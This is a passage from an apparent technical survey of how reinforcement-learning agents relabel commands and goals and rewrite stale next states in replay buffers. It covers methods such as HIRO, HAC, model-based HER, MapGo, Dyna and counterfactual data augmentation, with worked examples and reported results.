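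However, HAC needs a reward that doesn't depend on the controller's route, because a perfect controller might have taken a different route to the same place. Levy and colleagues use a reward of −1 for each command that does not reach the final goal and 0 for one that does. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, give the example of two controllers that reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way. Changing the command to that place does not make the rewards interchangeable. HIRO can handle such tasks because it keeps the recorded actions and looks for a command that would reproduce them.

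HAC's relabelled data also contain only commands the agent completed, so the upper policy learns nothing about distant commands and may come to prefer them because its network overestimates their value. HAC therefore tests some commands by having the controller act without exploration noise. If the controller misses, the program stores the original command with a penalty of −H, where H is the maximum number of attempts the controller gets. It also sets the discount factor to 0, so that the penalty doesn't depend on what happened next. Agents did much worse without these tests, and also when the program penalised every miss, including those caused by exploration.

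Hindsight bias affects HAC's commands as well as HER's goals, and the tests only partly correct for it. If a command to cross an icy patch often lands the robot in a ditch, HAC relabels those failures as commands to go to the ditch, so the original command is recorded as failing only in tests. Levy and colleagues note that relabelled transitions usually far outnumber test penalties.

In Levy and colleagues' experiments, agents with three levels beat agents with two on every task, and both beat agents with one. Two-level HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on a pendulum, a robot arm and a simulated ant. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method rewrites commands, because only HAC also used hindsight goals at both levels.

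Relabelling with achieved states can also turn recorded demonstrations into training data for a hierarchy. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes Relay Policy Learning, which labels each demonstrated step with states that came later. The controller's data and the upper policy's data have separate limits on how many steps ahead those states can be. Because the demonstrations need not contain commands, this method creates labels rather than replacing existing ones, as HIRO and HAC do.

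### Commands with a deadline

HAC's labels can still become stale when part of the environment moves on its own. Gürtler and colleagues consider an agent that has to step onto a moving platform. The commands specify only the agent's position, since it doesn't control the platform. A slow controller may reach the edge just as the platform arrives. After more training, it carries out the same command faster and arrives before the platform does. HAC's relabelling makes the command match the position the agent reached, but the platform's recorded position still depends on how fast the old controller was.

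Gürtler and colleagues' method, HiTS, adds a time to each command, such as "be at the edge in 12 steps". The controller keeps control until that time is up, so its speed no longer affects when the upper policy makes its next decision. HiTS still replaces a missed position with the achieved one, but does not change the time. Gürtler and colleagues proved that this makes outcomes consistent throughout training if the agent does not influence the moving part of the environment. HiTS reintroduces a small inconsistency when it tests a command or leaves one unchanged because it succeeded.

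On the platform task, HiTS reached an average success rate of about 86%, while HAC stalled at about 40%. HAC did worse when its states and commands also included the absolute time, because the controller kept pursuing commands whose deadline had passed. In a tennis task, a robot arm had to hit a ball into a target area. HAC returned a few balls at first, but its performance fell after about 1.5 million steps as its controller became faster. HiTS succeeded about 40% of the time after 20 million steps, but results varied widely between runs.

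### Simulating what the controller would do now

The line example shows a weakness in HIRO's score. The score depends on what the new controller would do in state 2 after the first step, but with a command of 3 the new controller would be at 2.4. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) object in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* that the current controller may never revisit the stored states, and that the resulting errors accumulate over the c steps. They also criticise HAC because its labels reflect what an old controller achieved.

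Their method, GCMR, uses a learned transition model to simulate the current controller under each candidate command. It then compares the simulated actions with the recorded ones. To limit errors from the model, it mixes each predicted state with the stored one:

ŝ_{i+1} = (1 − ρ^{i−t}) · model(ŝ_i, â_i) + ρ^{i−t} · s_{i+1}, with ρ = 0.95.

The correction is mild. The model has no weight in the first step, so GCMR would give the same scores as HIRO in the two-step example. For a ten-step command, the model's weight reaches only 34% by the last action.

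Relying fully on the simulation would not necessarily produce better labels. In the line example, the simulated actions are 2.4 and 0.48 for a command of 3, and 2 and 0.4 for a command of 2.5. The squared errors are 0.43 and 0.36, so the program would choose 2.5. But the new controller would then end at 2.4, whereas a command of 3 would take it to 2.88, closer to the recorded 3. With a command of 3, its first step is longer than the recorded one and its second is shorter. Both differences add to the squared error, although they nearly cancel in the final position.

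Wang and colleagues found another problem, which is that relabelling can produce commands unlike any the agent has used. They reduce this with soft relabelling, which moves the old command only part of the way towards the new one:

g ← g + δ (g̃ − g) / ‖g̃ − g‖.

With δ = 0.5, the command in the example changes from 4 to 3.5. The distance δ is fixed, so a small value corrects too little, while a value larger than the gap would overshoot the new command. In a large ant maze, setting δ too small or too large reduced performance.

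One comparison tested the relabelling methods on a U-shaped ant maze, with five runs for each. Agents learned faster with HIRO's or HAC's relabelling than with none, and HIRO's did better than HAC's. GCMR's simulation with soft relabelling did slightly better than HIRO's method, but without soft relabelling it did worse early in training. The comparison also included MapGo, which replaces a goal with one found by simulation.

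GCMR did well in most of its tests, but Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to two components other than the model-based relabelling. One limits how sharply the controller's value estimates can change with its actions, and the other uses the upper policy's values to guide the controller. They say the relabelling had no significant effect, possibly because prediction errors build up over long rollouts.

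### Work in 2025 and 2026

HIRO's approach is still in use. Hu, Zhou and Ho (2025), in *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots*, applied it to a simulated wheeled robot and reported a success rate at least 56.59% higher than that of DDPG and its variants. They also added a hierarchy, a new reward and different exploration noise, so the relabelling may account for little of the gain.

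In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Level Synchronization*, Kim, Xuan and colleagues (2026) object that HIRO only estimates which command fits the current controller. They calculate the command directly with a normalising flow, a neural network that turns a command into an action when run forwards and recovers the command from the action when run backwards.

A flow's input and output must have the same number of dimensions, but a command and a motor action usually don't. Kim and colleagues therefore use a normal network to control the robot and train a separate flow alongside it, with a shared loss to make the two agree. The recovered command is accurate only to the extent that they do. Inversion also can't remove the mismatch in the line example, where the two recorded actions require different commands. Kim and colleagues report that their agents learned faster and performed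 better than HIRO on standard simulated tasks.

Other researchers change how the upper policy chooses commands or learns from them. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) argues that hindsight relabelling makes the upper policy repeat ineffective commands, because it counts even a poor result as a success. It gives the upper policy a positive return only when the controller reaches the assigned subgoal, and records failures and partial successes separately. *S3* (2026) instead rewards the upper policy for choosing commands whose outcomes under the current controller are predictable.

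Liu and Jing point out that relabelling also changes which command the agent learns about. In the line example, the corrected record provides information about a command of 3, but the upper policy had chosen 4 and may need an estimate of what 4 is worth now. In 16 agents they trained with relabelling, only 27.9% of relabelled training examples kept their original command.

Their method, HTB, learns about the original command from single steps. Let n be the number of steps left before the next command. HTB learns

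Q_n(s, g, a) = E[r + V_{n−1}(s′, g′)] if n > 1,

Q_1(s, g, a) = E[r + γV_c(s′, new command)],

where g′ is the remaining command and V_n(s, g) is the value of Q_n for the action that the current controller would choose. A recorded step shows what a motor action does whatever the command was, so old data remain valid here for the same reason that they do in one-step Q-learning. The first step in the example shows what happens if the robot moves 2 and then lets the current controller finish the command of 4. But the current controller would move 3.2, so the agent also needs records of similar moves, or a network that generalises well enough to do without them.

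HTB gives these one-step updates a weight of only 5% and the other 95% to targets that sum several recorded rewards, usually with HIRO-style relabelling. On Ant Fall, HTB succeeded 32.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own version of HIRO, averaged over five runs. On Ant Push, the rates were 14.0% and 0%, but the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. Liu and Jing's version of HIRO performed far below the published one, for which Nachum and colleagues reported 66% on Ant Fall and 92% on Ant Push, though those rates were for the best policy found during training.

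Liu and Jing also found that turning off relabelling raised HTB's success rate from 32.4% to 96.1% on a robot-arm task with sparse rewards. An agent without the one-step updates reached 95.4% on the same task with relabelling off, so those updates were not the main reason for the high score. Average success was higher without relabelling in 60 of the 64 robot-arm configurations that mixed the two kinds of update. On Ant Push and Ant Fall, whether relabelling helped depended on the weight given to each kind of update.

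## Choosing new goals by simulating the current policy

A learned transition model can supply substitute goals as well as commands. *MapGo* (2021) argues that the goals in hindsight experience replay (HER) come from paths taken by an old policy and may not suit the current one. They also lack variety, because each transition can get goals only from its own episode.

In the earlier corridor example, the robot started in cell 5 with cell 9 as its goal but drove left to cell 1. Even after the robot has learned to drive right, HER can relabel that first step, from cell 5 to cell 4, only with cells 4, 3, 2 and 1. With a transition model, the robot can instead simulate where its current policy would go from cell 4 and choose a goal from that path.

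### How the simulation works

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *MHER*, introduced model-based HER, which relabels 80% of the transitions in each training batch. (Multi-step HER is a different method with the same abbreviation.) For a transition from s_t to s_{t+1} with goal g, the program does the following:

1. It starts at the stored next state, s_{t+1}.
2. It runs the current policy in the model for five steps, with g as the goal.
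3. It picks a random state from this path, which includes s_{t+1} itself, and turns it into a new goal g′.
4. It recomputes the reward for g′ and trains on the stored state, action and next state with the new goal and reward.

If the robot in the corridor now drives right, its simulated path runs from cell 4 to cell 9. Suppose the program picks cell 7 as the new goal. In the rewritten record, driving left from cell 5 to cell 4 earns −1, because cell 4 is not the goal.

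The simulation can't start at s_t, because the current policy might choose a different action there. The recorded action and next state would then no longer belong to the path.

The model is a single neural network that predicts the change in state. It trains on 100 batches before the agent starts learning, and then on every batch the agent uses.

MapGo's version, called foresight goal inference, uses an ensemble of six networks. Each predicts a normal distribution over next states, and the program picks one network at random for each simulated step. Each rollout has a random length, and its last state becomes the new goal. To limit model errors, rollouts run for at most 20, 30 or 50 steps depending on the task, and the program uses ordinary HER for goals further ahead.

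The paper is inconsistent about two details. The simulated agent pursues the original goal in the formula, but a goal that HER has drawn from the recorded trajectory in the pseudocode. The pseudocode also applies the limit to the length of the recorded trajectory. Read literally, it would give every full 100-step episode ordinary hindsight goals, so it is unclear how many goals in the experiments came from simulation.

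### What a wrong model can spoil

Only the goal is imaginary in a relabelled transition. The state, action and next state come from the real environment, and the reward is correct because it is calculated from real data with a known function. If the model is missing a wall, it may produce a goal inside that wall. The agent then wastes a training example on a goal it can never reach, but learns nothing false about how the robot moves.

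Such examples may even be useful. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) warns that agents that choose their own targets can commit to impossible ones, and that HER does not prevent this because it trains them only on targets they have experienced.

This protection doesn't cover everything model-based HER learns. It also trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, by minimising

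−Q(s_t, π(s_t, g′), g′) + α ‖a_t − π(s_t, g′)‖², with α = 3.

In the corridor, the second term pulls the policy towards driving left from cell 5 when the goal is cell 7. The current policy reached cell 7 in spite of that action, so the term pushes the policy the wrong way even though the model's prediction was correct. The first term pulls it in the opposite direction once the value estimates are accurate enough.

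MapGo is less protected from model errors because it also trains on entirely simulated transitions. These make up 95% of its training data, according to the settings listed in *MapGo*.

### Why the goals move towards the target

An untrained policy moves the agent aimlessly, so the simulated states stay close to the recorded ones. As the policy improves, the same stored transition produces goals closer to the assigned target. The agent therefore gets gradually harder goals without a hand-designed schedule.

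Yang and colleagues support this with an upper bound on the distance D between the simulated states and the target:

D ≤ −C · J(π) + (C + ε)/(1 − γ) + 2γCε_m/(1 − γ)²

D is a discounted sum of squared distances, and C is the largest squared distance between any two goals. J(π) is the policy's expected return when each step within a small threshold ε of the goal earns 1, and ε_m is the model error. For a policy that never reaches the goal, J is 0 and the bound is almost uninformative. For a perfect policy, J is 1/(1 − γ), so all the terms with C cancel except the one for model error.

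In MapGo's simplest experiment, a point started in one corner of a 20-by-20 square and had to reach a small area near the opposite corner. The buffer contained trajectories from an untrained policy. As training went on, MapGo's goals for these same trajectories moved towards the target area, while HER's stayed on the old paths. Agents also learned faster with the simulated goals.

The rollout length limits this movement. The point can move up to 1 unit in each direction per step, so MapGo's 20 simulated steps are just enough to cross the square. Model-based HER simulates only five steps, which keeps its goals closer to the recorded states.

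### What the lower bound guarantees

For the imitation part of model-based HER, Yang and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≥ −(nγⁿ / 2σ²) L + C₁ε_m + C₂.

Here L is the average squared difference between the recorded action and the policy's action for the new goal, n is the number of simulated steps, and σ² is the variance of the policy's random noise. C₂ is a constant, and C₁ is −2γ/(1 − γ)². Imitating the relabelled data more closely therefore raises a lower bound on the return.

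The model error ε_m is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to the same event. At MapGo's discount factor of 0.98, C₁ is −4,900, while the highest possible return is 50. An error of 0.01 would lower the bound by 49. The model in the experiments predicts a single next state, so its total variation distance from a deterministic environment is 1 unless the prediction is exactly right. The bound is then far too low to provide any information about the agent's return.

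The rollout length n appears only in the first term. At a discount factor of 0.98, nγⁿ is about 4.5 for five steps and 18 for 50 steps, so a given imitation error lowers the bound more in the longer rollout. The model-error term does not depend on n, although model errors accumulate over a rollout in practice, so the bound can't be used to choose the best rollout length.

The proof also assumes that the current policy collected the data. A lemma in the same paper shows that dropping this assumption loosens the bound by 4ε_π/(1 − γ)², where ε_π measures how far the policy has changed. The theorem sets this term to zero, even though a replay buffer mostly contains actions from older policies. The theorem also does not cover the value learning or show that simulated goals are better than HER's. Raising the lower bound on a policy's return does not guarantee that the return itself rises.

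### Whether simulated goals reduce hindsight bias

Simulated goals are probably still subject to hindsight bias, even though they don't depend on what happened after the recorded next state. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *MapGo* tested this, and the following argument is an inference from the formula that Schramm and colleagues derived for HER.

In that formula, the bias comes from the ratio p(g | s′)/p(g | s, a), which compares the probability of a label given the next state with its probability given only the current state and action. Labels from a simulation that starts at s′ also depend on the next state. The simulation changes the ratio, because the current policy may go somewhere else from s′, but there is no reason to expect the new ratio to be 1.

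In the earlier example, a risky move reaches g 25% of the time and otherwise strands the agent. If the model correctly predicts that a stranded agent stays stranded, a simulation after a failure never reaches g. A simulation after a success starts at g. If the agent stays there, the labels are the same as HER's, and 62.5% of the transitions labelled g are successes.

One possible remedy is to sample a new next state from the model, given s and the recorded action, and continue the simulation from there to find the goal. The program would still train on the recorded next state. With an accurate model, the label would then be independent of the recorded outcome, and 25% of the transitions labelled g would be successes. The model would have to predict a distribution, as MapGo's does, because a model that predicts only an average outcome would leave out the random variation.

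### Results on reaching and walking tasks

Yang and colleagues tested model-based HER on five tasks in which a point or a robot arm had to reach a position. Training lasted between 3,000 and 45,000 steps, depending on the task. In their learning curves, model-based HER learned faster than DDPG, HER and three other methods.

The ablations separate the effect of the new goals from the effect of imitation. Agents trained with simulated goals but no imitation still learned faster than agents trained with HER. Imitation without training the value network on simulated goals failed on two of the arm tasks. Five-step rollouts worked best among the lengths tested (0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 steps).

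Greater variety alone does not explain the improvement. Adding small random errors to HER's goals helped slightly on two tasks and hurt on a third, while drawing goals at random from the whole goal space did not work. A transition model with one hidden layer did about as well as one with four. This may be because errors in the goal do little harm, or because these tasks are easy to model.

MapGo was tested on harder tasks, including one in which a simulated four-legged ant had to walk to a random target. After about 200,000 steps, MapGo succeeded 95% of the time, while OMEGA, the best competing method, succeeded about 40% of the time. On a simple arm task, OMEGA did better when it used 50 times as many training updates as MapGo, but MapGo did better when both used the same number.

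However, most of MapGo's advantage seems to come from training on simulated transitions. In an ablation, the ant learned almost as fast with this component alone as with the full method. Foresight goals alone clearly beat HER but helped much less. Learning was also much faster when the simulated ant in those transitions pursued goals from recorded trajectories than when it always pursued the original goal.

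MapGo performed poorly on some robotic tasks. When a robot arm had to push a box, the learned model's error grew during training. *MapGo* attributes this to sudden changes in the dynamics, since a small movement can separate the arm from the box. Yang and colleagues also had trouble fitting models to difficult manipulation tasks.

### When the object never moves

Goal relabelling has another problem in tasks where a robot arm must push a box to a goal position. An untrained arm rarely touches the box, so the position HER chooses as the new goal is usually where the box already was. Every action then gets the reward for success, and the agent can't tell which actions are useful. *MRHER* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) credits earlier work on Filtered-HER with identifying this problem first.

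Huang and colleagues argue that simulation can make this worse. The model trains mainly on data in which the box stays still, so it learns to predict that the box will not move. Even if the arm pushed the box later in the episode, a short simulation from the current transition may end before the push.

Foresight relabelling picks a random later state from the same episode and starts the simulation there. Suppose the arm first moves the box at step 30. When relabelling step 10, the program can start the simulation from step 35 and choose a goal near the box's new position. The action at step 10 then gets a reward of −1, because the box was not yet at that goal.

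The simulation lasts three steps, which worked best in two tasks. If a simulated goal is so close to the starting state's goal that the reward function doesn't distinguish them, the program uses the starting state's goal. This avoids nearly identical goals and produces more successful examples.

MRHER also divides a task into stages, such as reaching the box and then pushing it, and uses the policy for the first stage to help the agent explore the next. RHER, an earlier method, does this without a transition model. The table shows how many steps in the real environment each method needed to succeed 95% of the time:

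| Method | Pushing | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| HER | 1,170,000 | 2,175,000 |
| Imaginary HER | About 80,000 | About 300,000 |
| RHER | 72,500 | 245,000 |
| MRHER | 62,500 | 210,000 |

Most of MRHER's improvement over HER already appears in RHER, so it doesn't come from simulated goals. MRHER needed about 14% fewer steps than RHER, but it also took random actions 5% of the time, compared with 20% for RHER. A drawer task tests the relabelling better, because Huang and colleagues kept the stages and changed only how the program chose goals. Agents learned faster with foresight relabelling than with model-based HER's relabelling.

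### Training on imaginary experience

*Imaginary Hindsight Experience Replay* (McCarthy, Wang and Redmond, 2021) introduces Imaginary HER, which uses a model to generate whole 50-step episodes. It then applies ordinary HER to both real and imaginary transitions. The states and actions in the imaginary transitions are simulated too, so model errors can teach the agent false dynamics.

The method uses five models and picks one at random for each step. After each model update, it empties the imaginary buffer and generates new episodes with the updated models, using both current and older policies to keep the data varied. The policy receives an input indicating whether a transition is real or imaginary. To encourage exploration, the agent receives a bonus where the five models disagree.

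Imaginary HER needed less real data than HER, by a factor of about 30 for reaching, 15 for pushing, 7 for pick-and-place and 4 for sliding. Pushing took 40 minutes of real experience instead of 10 hours. These results come from three runs per task in simulated environments. On sliding, imaginary HER ended with a lower success rate than HER because small errors in the predicted friction led to shots with the wrong direction or force.

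In one run with a single model, the policy learned to move the imaginary cube without touching it. Real experience would normally correct the model, but the old imaginary data would still contain rewards for doing this. Regenerating the data therefore helped a lot with one model, though it made little difference with five.

The agent could also get stuck because its model lacked the right training data. In pick-and-place, the model initially predicted that the cube would always fall back to the table. The policy therefore couldn't learn to lift the cube in simulation, so it collected few of the real examples of lifting that would have corrected the model. The exploration bonus helped break this cycle, but learning still stalled for a while at a success rate of 50% to 65%.

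### Later methods

More recent work has mostly looked for other ways to get useful goals. *MGDA* (Lei, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses a model to connect recorded trajectories when the agent can't collect more data. For a transition with a hindsight goal g, it looks in another trajectory for a state from which the model predicts the agent will reach g in one step. It then takes the new goal from later in that trajectory. The new goal is a recorded state, and the model only checks whether the two trajectories connect.

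They tested this on three mazes by adding it to an imitation method called DWSL. The table shows success rates for different amounts of data:

| Maze | DWSL, 100,000 transitions | With MGDA, 100,000 transitions | DWSL, 100 million transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 50.2% | 72.4% | 63.7% |
| Medium | 21.3% | 52.6% | 28.3% |
| Large | 11.3% | 36.7% | 21.3% |

Connecting trajectories helped more than collecting a thousand times as much data. But gains were small in some of the larger mazes when the agent worked from images. Lei and colleagues also note that results may depend on the number of layers in the network. Their method relabels a transition with goals from outside its own episode, but it does not use the current policy to choose them.

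*GCHR* uses the current policy without a transition model. It takes goals the agent visited during an episode and calculates which actions a slightly delayed copy of the policy would choose for each. It then pulls the policy for the original goal towards the average of these choices. This assumes states reached on the way to one goal are also useful for reaching others.

On eight robot tasks, GCHR did better than model-based HER and all the other methods tested. In an ant maze, model-based HER's simulated goals brought the agent closer to the target area, but only GCHR reached it. *GCHR* attributes model-based HER's failure to errors in the transition model.

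*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the motionless-box problem by using a learned model to detect interactions and decide which trajectories to relabel. Two papers from 2026 also keep recorded goals. *ACDC* ranks trajectories by diversity and quality, weighting the two according to the agent's progress, and *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* replaces a single hindsight goal with a set of acceptable goals.

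## Rewriting what happened next when the environment has changed

When the environment has changed, for example because a motor has worn out or a door has closed, the recorded outcome is out of date, and the agent has to replace the next state and the reward. This is the most drastic kind of rewriting because it discards the environment's actual response to the action, whereas relabelling with a simulated goal leaves the recorded outcome unchanged.

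### One step of Dyna from a stored state

The program keeps the state s and the action a, and gets everything else from the current transition model:

ŝ′ ~ p_model(s′ | s, a), r̂ = r(s, a, ŝ′).

The agent then trains on s, a, r̂ and ŝ′. If the reward function is unknown or has changed too, the agent also has to learn a reward model.

Suppose a boat moves along a canal according to

s′ = s + a + b + noise,

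where b is the push of the wind. The reward is minus the distance to a mooring at 2. On a calm day, with b = 0, the boat started at 0, took action 2 and ended at 2.3, for a reward of −0.3. The wind has since changed b to −1. A correct model now gives an average next state of 1, so the rewritten record might show the boat ending at 1 with a reward of −1.

Next-state rewriting is one step of Dyna. In each simulated step, Sutton's agent picks a state and an action, gets a next state and reward from its model, and updates its values as if the step had really happened. In his experiments, the simulated actions came from the policy or were random. If the state and action come from the replay buffer instead, Dyna and next-state rewriting are the same method.

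The agent uses only the state and action from the original transition, and a Dyna agent could equally well try a new action in the stored state. The advantage of the recorded action is that the model has trained on at least one example of it.

Rewriting also disconnects the transition from the rest of its episode. The next stored transition starts at 2.3, but the rewritten one ends with the boat at 1. The agent can still use one-step targets, but for longer targets it has to continue the simulation, and each further step can add model error.

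### Why the model may repeat the old outcome

The model learns from the same outdated experience that the program rewrites. If the boat has not returned to position 0 since the wind changed, a model that stores a separate prediction for each position still predicts that action 2 leads to position 2, so the program rewrites the old record with the same outdated outcome.

Training the model on its own rewritten data makes this worse. Suppose the model averages ten records of action 2 at position 0. The eight from before the change average 2 and the two from after it average 1, so the model predicts 1.8. If the program overwrites all ten records with 1.8 and retrains the model on them, the prediction stays at 1.8, and the two records that could have corrected it are gone.

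If the program overwrites only the eight old records, the prediction falls to 1.64, then to about 1.51, and eventually to 1. Discarding the old records would have brought it to 1 immediately. So it is safer to train the model on the recorded outcomes and use the rewritten ones only for learning values.

Next-state rewriting is most useful when the model can generalise. If the boat's model uses a single value of b for the whole canal, a few trips along any part of it will correct the model's predictions even for places the boat has not revisited. But if half the canal is sheltered, the same assumption would make the program replace records that were still correct with wrong ones.

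In one maze experiment, Sutton blocked the short path to the goal after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna agents based on Q-learning found the detour after about 800 more steps, because they kept running into the new barrier and so collected fresh data where their model was wrong. In another maze, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route open. The ordinary Dyna agent never found it, since its old route still worked and its model still contained a wall where the shortcut was.

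An agent with an exploration bonus did find the shortcut. Sutton added ε√n to the reward in each update, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and ε is a small constant. Simulated steps passed this bonus back to earlier states, so the agent planned trips to places it had not checked for a long time. These trips slightly reduced its reward while the maze stayed the same.

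An agent with a model can fail to adapt even when fresh data are available. An earlier Dyna design, which learned its policy separately from its values, received almost no reward after the short path closed.

### Keeping the noise and changing the rule

Drawing a new next state from the model also discards the random variation in the original step. In the example, the boat went 0.3 further than expected, perhaps because of a ripple. A counterfactual version keeps this 0.3 when computing where the boat would have ended up in today's wind.

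Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, set out the general method. They use a structural causal model, which writes each random outcome as a fixed function of its causes and an independent noise term. For the boat, the program does the following:

1. It infers the noise from the record using the old rule: 2.3 − 0 − 2 − 0 = 0.3.
2. It replaces the old rule with the new one, so that b = −1.
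3. It recomputes the outcome with the same noise: 0 + 2 − 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

The two ways of rewriting give different records:

| Record | Noise | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | 0.3 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| New draw from the model | −0.4, for example | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Counterfactual | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

Buesing and colleagues proved that, with a correct model, counterfactual outcomes averaged over the data have the same distribution as fresh simulations. Counterfactuals have an advantage over fresh simulations when the noise is hard to model. If the canal has rare, violent gusts, a model that draws gusts from a bell curve will produce too few of them, whereas the recorded noise contains them at their true frequency.

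The method needs strong assumptions about the noise. It also needs both the old rule and the new one, and information about which applied to each record. If the program used the new rule in the first step, it would infer a noise of 1.3 and then compute a next state of 2.3, the same as the recorded one.

The noise must also have the same distribution before and after the change. If the new wind is gustier as well as stronger, the old noise values are too small.

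Finally, the model has to correctly describe how the noise enters. Suppose the true rule is s′ = s + (a + b)(1 + e), where e is the noise. The stored step then implies e = 0.15, and the rewritten next state is 1.15 instead of 1.3. A single record fits both rules equally well, so it can't be used to tell which is correct.

Buesing and colleagues tested their method on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. At each step, every tile had a 90% chance of looking empty whatever it contained, so the agent saw very little. The "noise" to infer was the level's layout. They gave the program the true rules for movement, observation and reward, and trained the model that infers layouts with access to the hidden states.

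The program's estimates of how well a policy would do were accurate when it inferred each level from a full recorded episode of 50 steps. They were far off when it generated levels from scratch, and many of those levels were unsolvable. Importance sampling failed on the same data, with a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies tested, because the data came from an agent that moved at random. Agents trained on the inferred levels also did better than agents trained on levels generated from scratch.

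These experiments changed the policy but not the environment. Buesing and colleagues' definition also allows a program to replace the environment's rules, as in the boat example, but they did not test this. They warn that wrongly inferred noise can make the agent too optimistic. If the program attributes a bad outcome to the agent's action when the environment was the cause, it will overestimate what other actions would have achieved.

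### Recombining parts of recorded outcomes

An agent can sometimes build a new outcome from recorded pieces instead of predicting one. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, which swaps independent parts between transitions. If a robot's two arms are far apart, the left arm's actions don't affect the right arm. CoDA can therefore combine the left arm's state, action and next state from one transition with the right arm's from another.

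A learned network estimates which parts of the next state depend on which parts of the current state and action. The program takes two transitions, swaps parts that are independent in both, and rejects the result if those parts would no longer be independent. For example, two arms that were each far from their partner might collide after a swap. With n transitions and m independent parts, there are up to nᵐ combinations.

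Pitis and colleagues trained agents to play a version of Pong from fixed datasets. They compared CoDA with MBPO, a Dyna-style method that uses seven learned models to predict next states. The table shows average success rates over ten runs, with three CoDA transitions for each real one:

| Real transitions | Real data only | With MBPO | With CoDA | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% | 46.8% |
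| 100,000 | 63.0% | 66.4% | 82.7% | 73.7% |
| 250,000 | 78.2% | 77.9% | 87.8% | 78.3% |

Predicted outcomes helped when data were scarce and made CoDA worse when data were plentiful. In a separate test with bouncing objects, the same network improved learning when it was used only to identify independent parts, but did poorly when it was used to generate next states, as in Dyna. Deciding whether two things interact seems easier than predicting exactly what they will do.

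CoDA assumes that the dynamics have not changed, so on its own it would turn stale transitions into more stale transitions. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which has an icy floor. Movement follows a different rule in each room, so swapping movements between the rooms would produce false data. Mixing data from before and after a change in the environment would cause the same problem.

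CoDA might still help after a change that affects only one part of the environment, though Pitis and colleagues did not test this. If the left arm's motor is damaged, the program could combine 10 new records of the left arm with 1,000 old records of the right one to get up to 10,000 valid transitions, as long as the arms stay apart.

### Tests with a changed reward

Few studies have directly tested next-state rewriting after an environment's dynamics change. Sutton's mazes are the clearest tests, and they are small enough for the model to be a table. Most later evidence concerns changed rewards, or which old data an agent should use to train its model.

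*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) used a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two targets, which initially give rewards of 4 and 2, so from most places the agent should head for the first. The first target's reward then falls to 1, and the agent is confined to a small zone around that target while it trains. To pass, it has to head for the second target from places it has not visited since the change.

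The physics stay the same throughout, so only the reward field needs rewriting. A stored arrival at the first target has a reward of 4, which should now be 1.

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple agents that stored their models in tables. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted when the environment changed. It used a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states. Another agent updated only the value of its current state, so the change never affected values elsewhere on the map. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions depended on what the old policy would do at the second step. A one-step model avoids that problem because it takes the action as an input.

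They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn neural-network models from images, on a simulated arm with two joints, and neither adapted. When the agents kept their old replay data, their models overestimated the reward for the first target. When the program cleared the buffer and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, DreamerV2's model predicted that reward correctly but forgot the rewards elsewhere. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train on a narrow range of new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

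Another experiment in the same paper, on mountain car, came closest to testing next-state rewriting. Wan and colleagues modified a linear version of Dyna so that each simulated step started from a recently visited state in a buffer. The original version started from artificial states that did not correspond to real ones, and failed to adapt. The modified version came close to the best possible return. Its model used features that limited each update to similar states, so training in the zone did not disturb predictions elsewhere. When Wan and colleagues used neural networks for the model and the values, the agent failed again because its reward predictions were wrong.

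### Forgetting only what the new data contradict

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by changing which transitions the agent deletes. An ordinary full buffer drops its oldest transition, regardless of where it was collected. The modified buffer drops the oldest transition near the newly added one, once that neighbourhood contains a set number of transitions. Old data around the first target therefore disappear quickly, while data from places the agent has not revisited remain.

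The agent needs a measure of distance to decide which states are near. At the start of training, a network learns this measure from random behaviour by placing states one step apart close together and other states further apart.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on mountain car and in a small grid world. On mountain car, the buffer stored about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. In the grid world, agents with very large ordinary buffers also reached nearly the best return for a while, but their performance fell as they dropped their records of the rest of the grid.

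PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 for the first target, whereas it predicted about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary buffer.

These two systems train on sequences, so deleting a step would leave a gap. The program instead blanks out the stale reward and keeps the state and action. This resembles rewriting, but the reward field stays empty until the agent returns and records a new value.

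Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes to the reward. They point out that a change in the physics can also change the number of steps between two states, so the agent would have to update its distance measure as well. For example, if a door closes between two neighbouring rooms, they may become many steps apart.

### Changing which data train the model

DreamerV2 already does something close to next-state rewriting when it trains its policy. It starts from stored states, chooses new actions with the current policy, and takes the outcomes from its model. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, found that such agents adapted slowly because they spent too little training on new experience. Their method replays a transition with a probability proportional to

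cβᵛ + (|L| + ε)^α,

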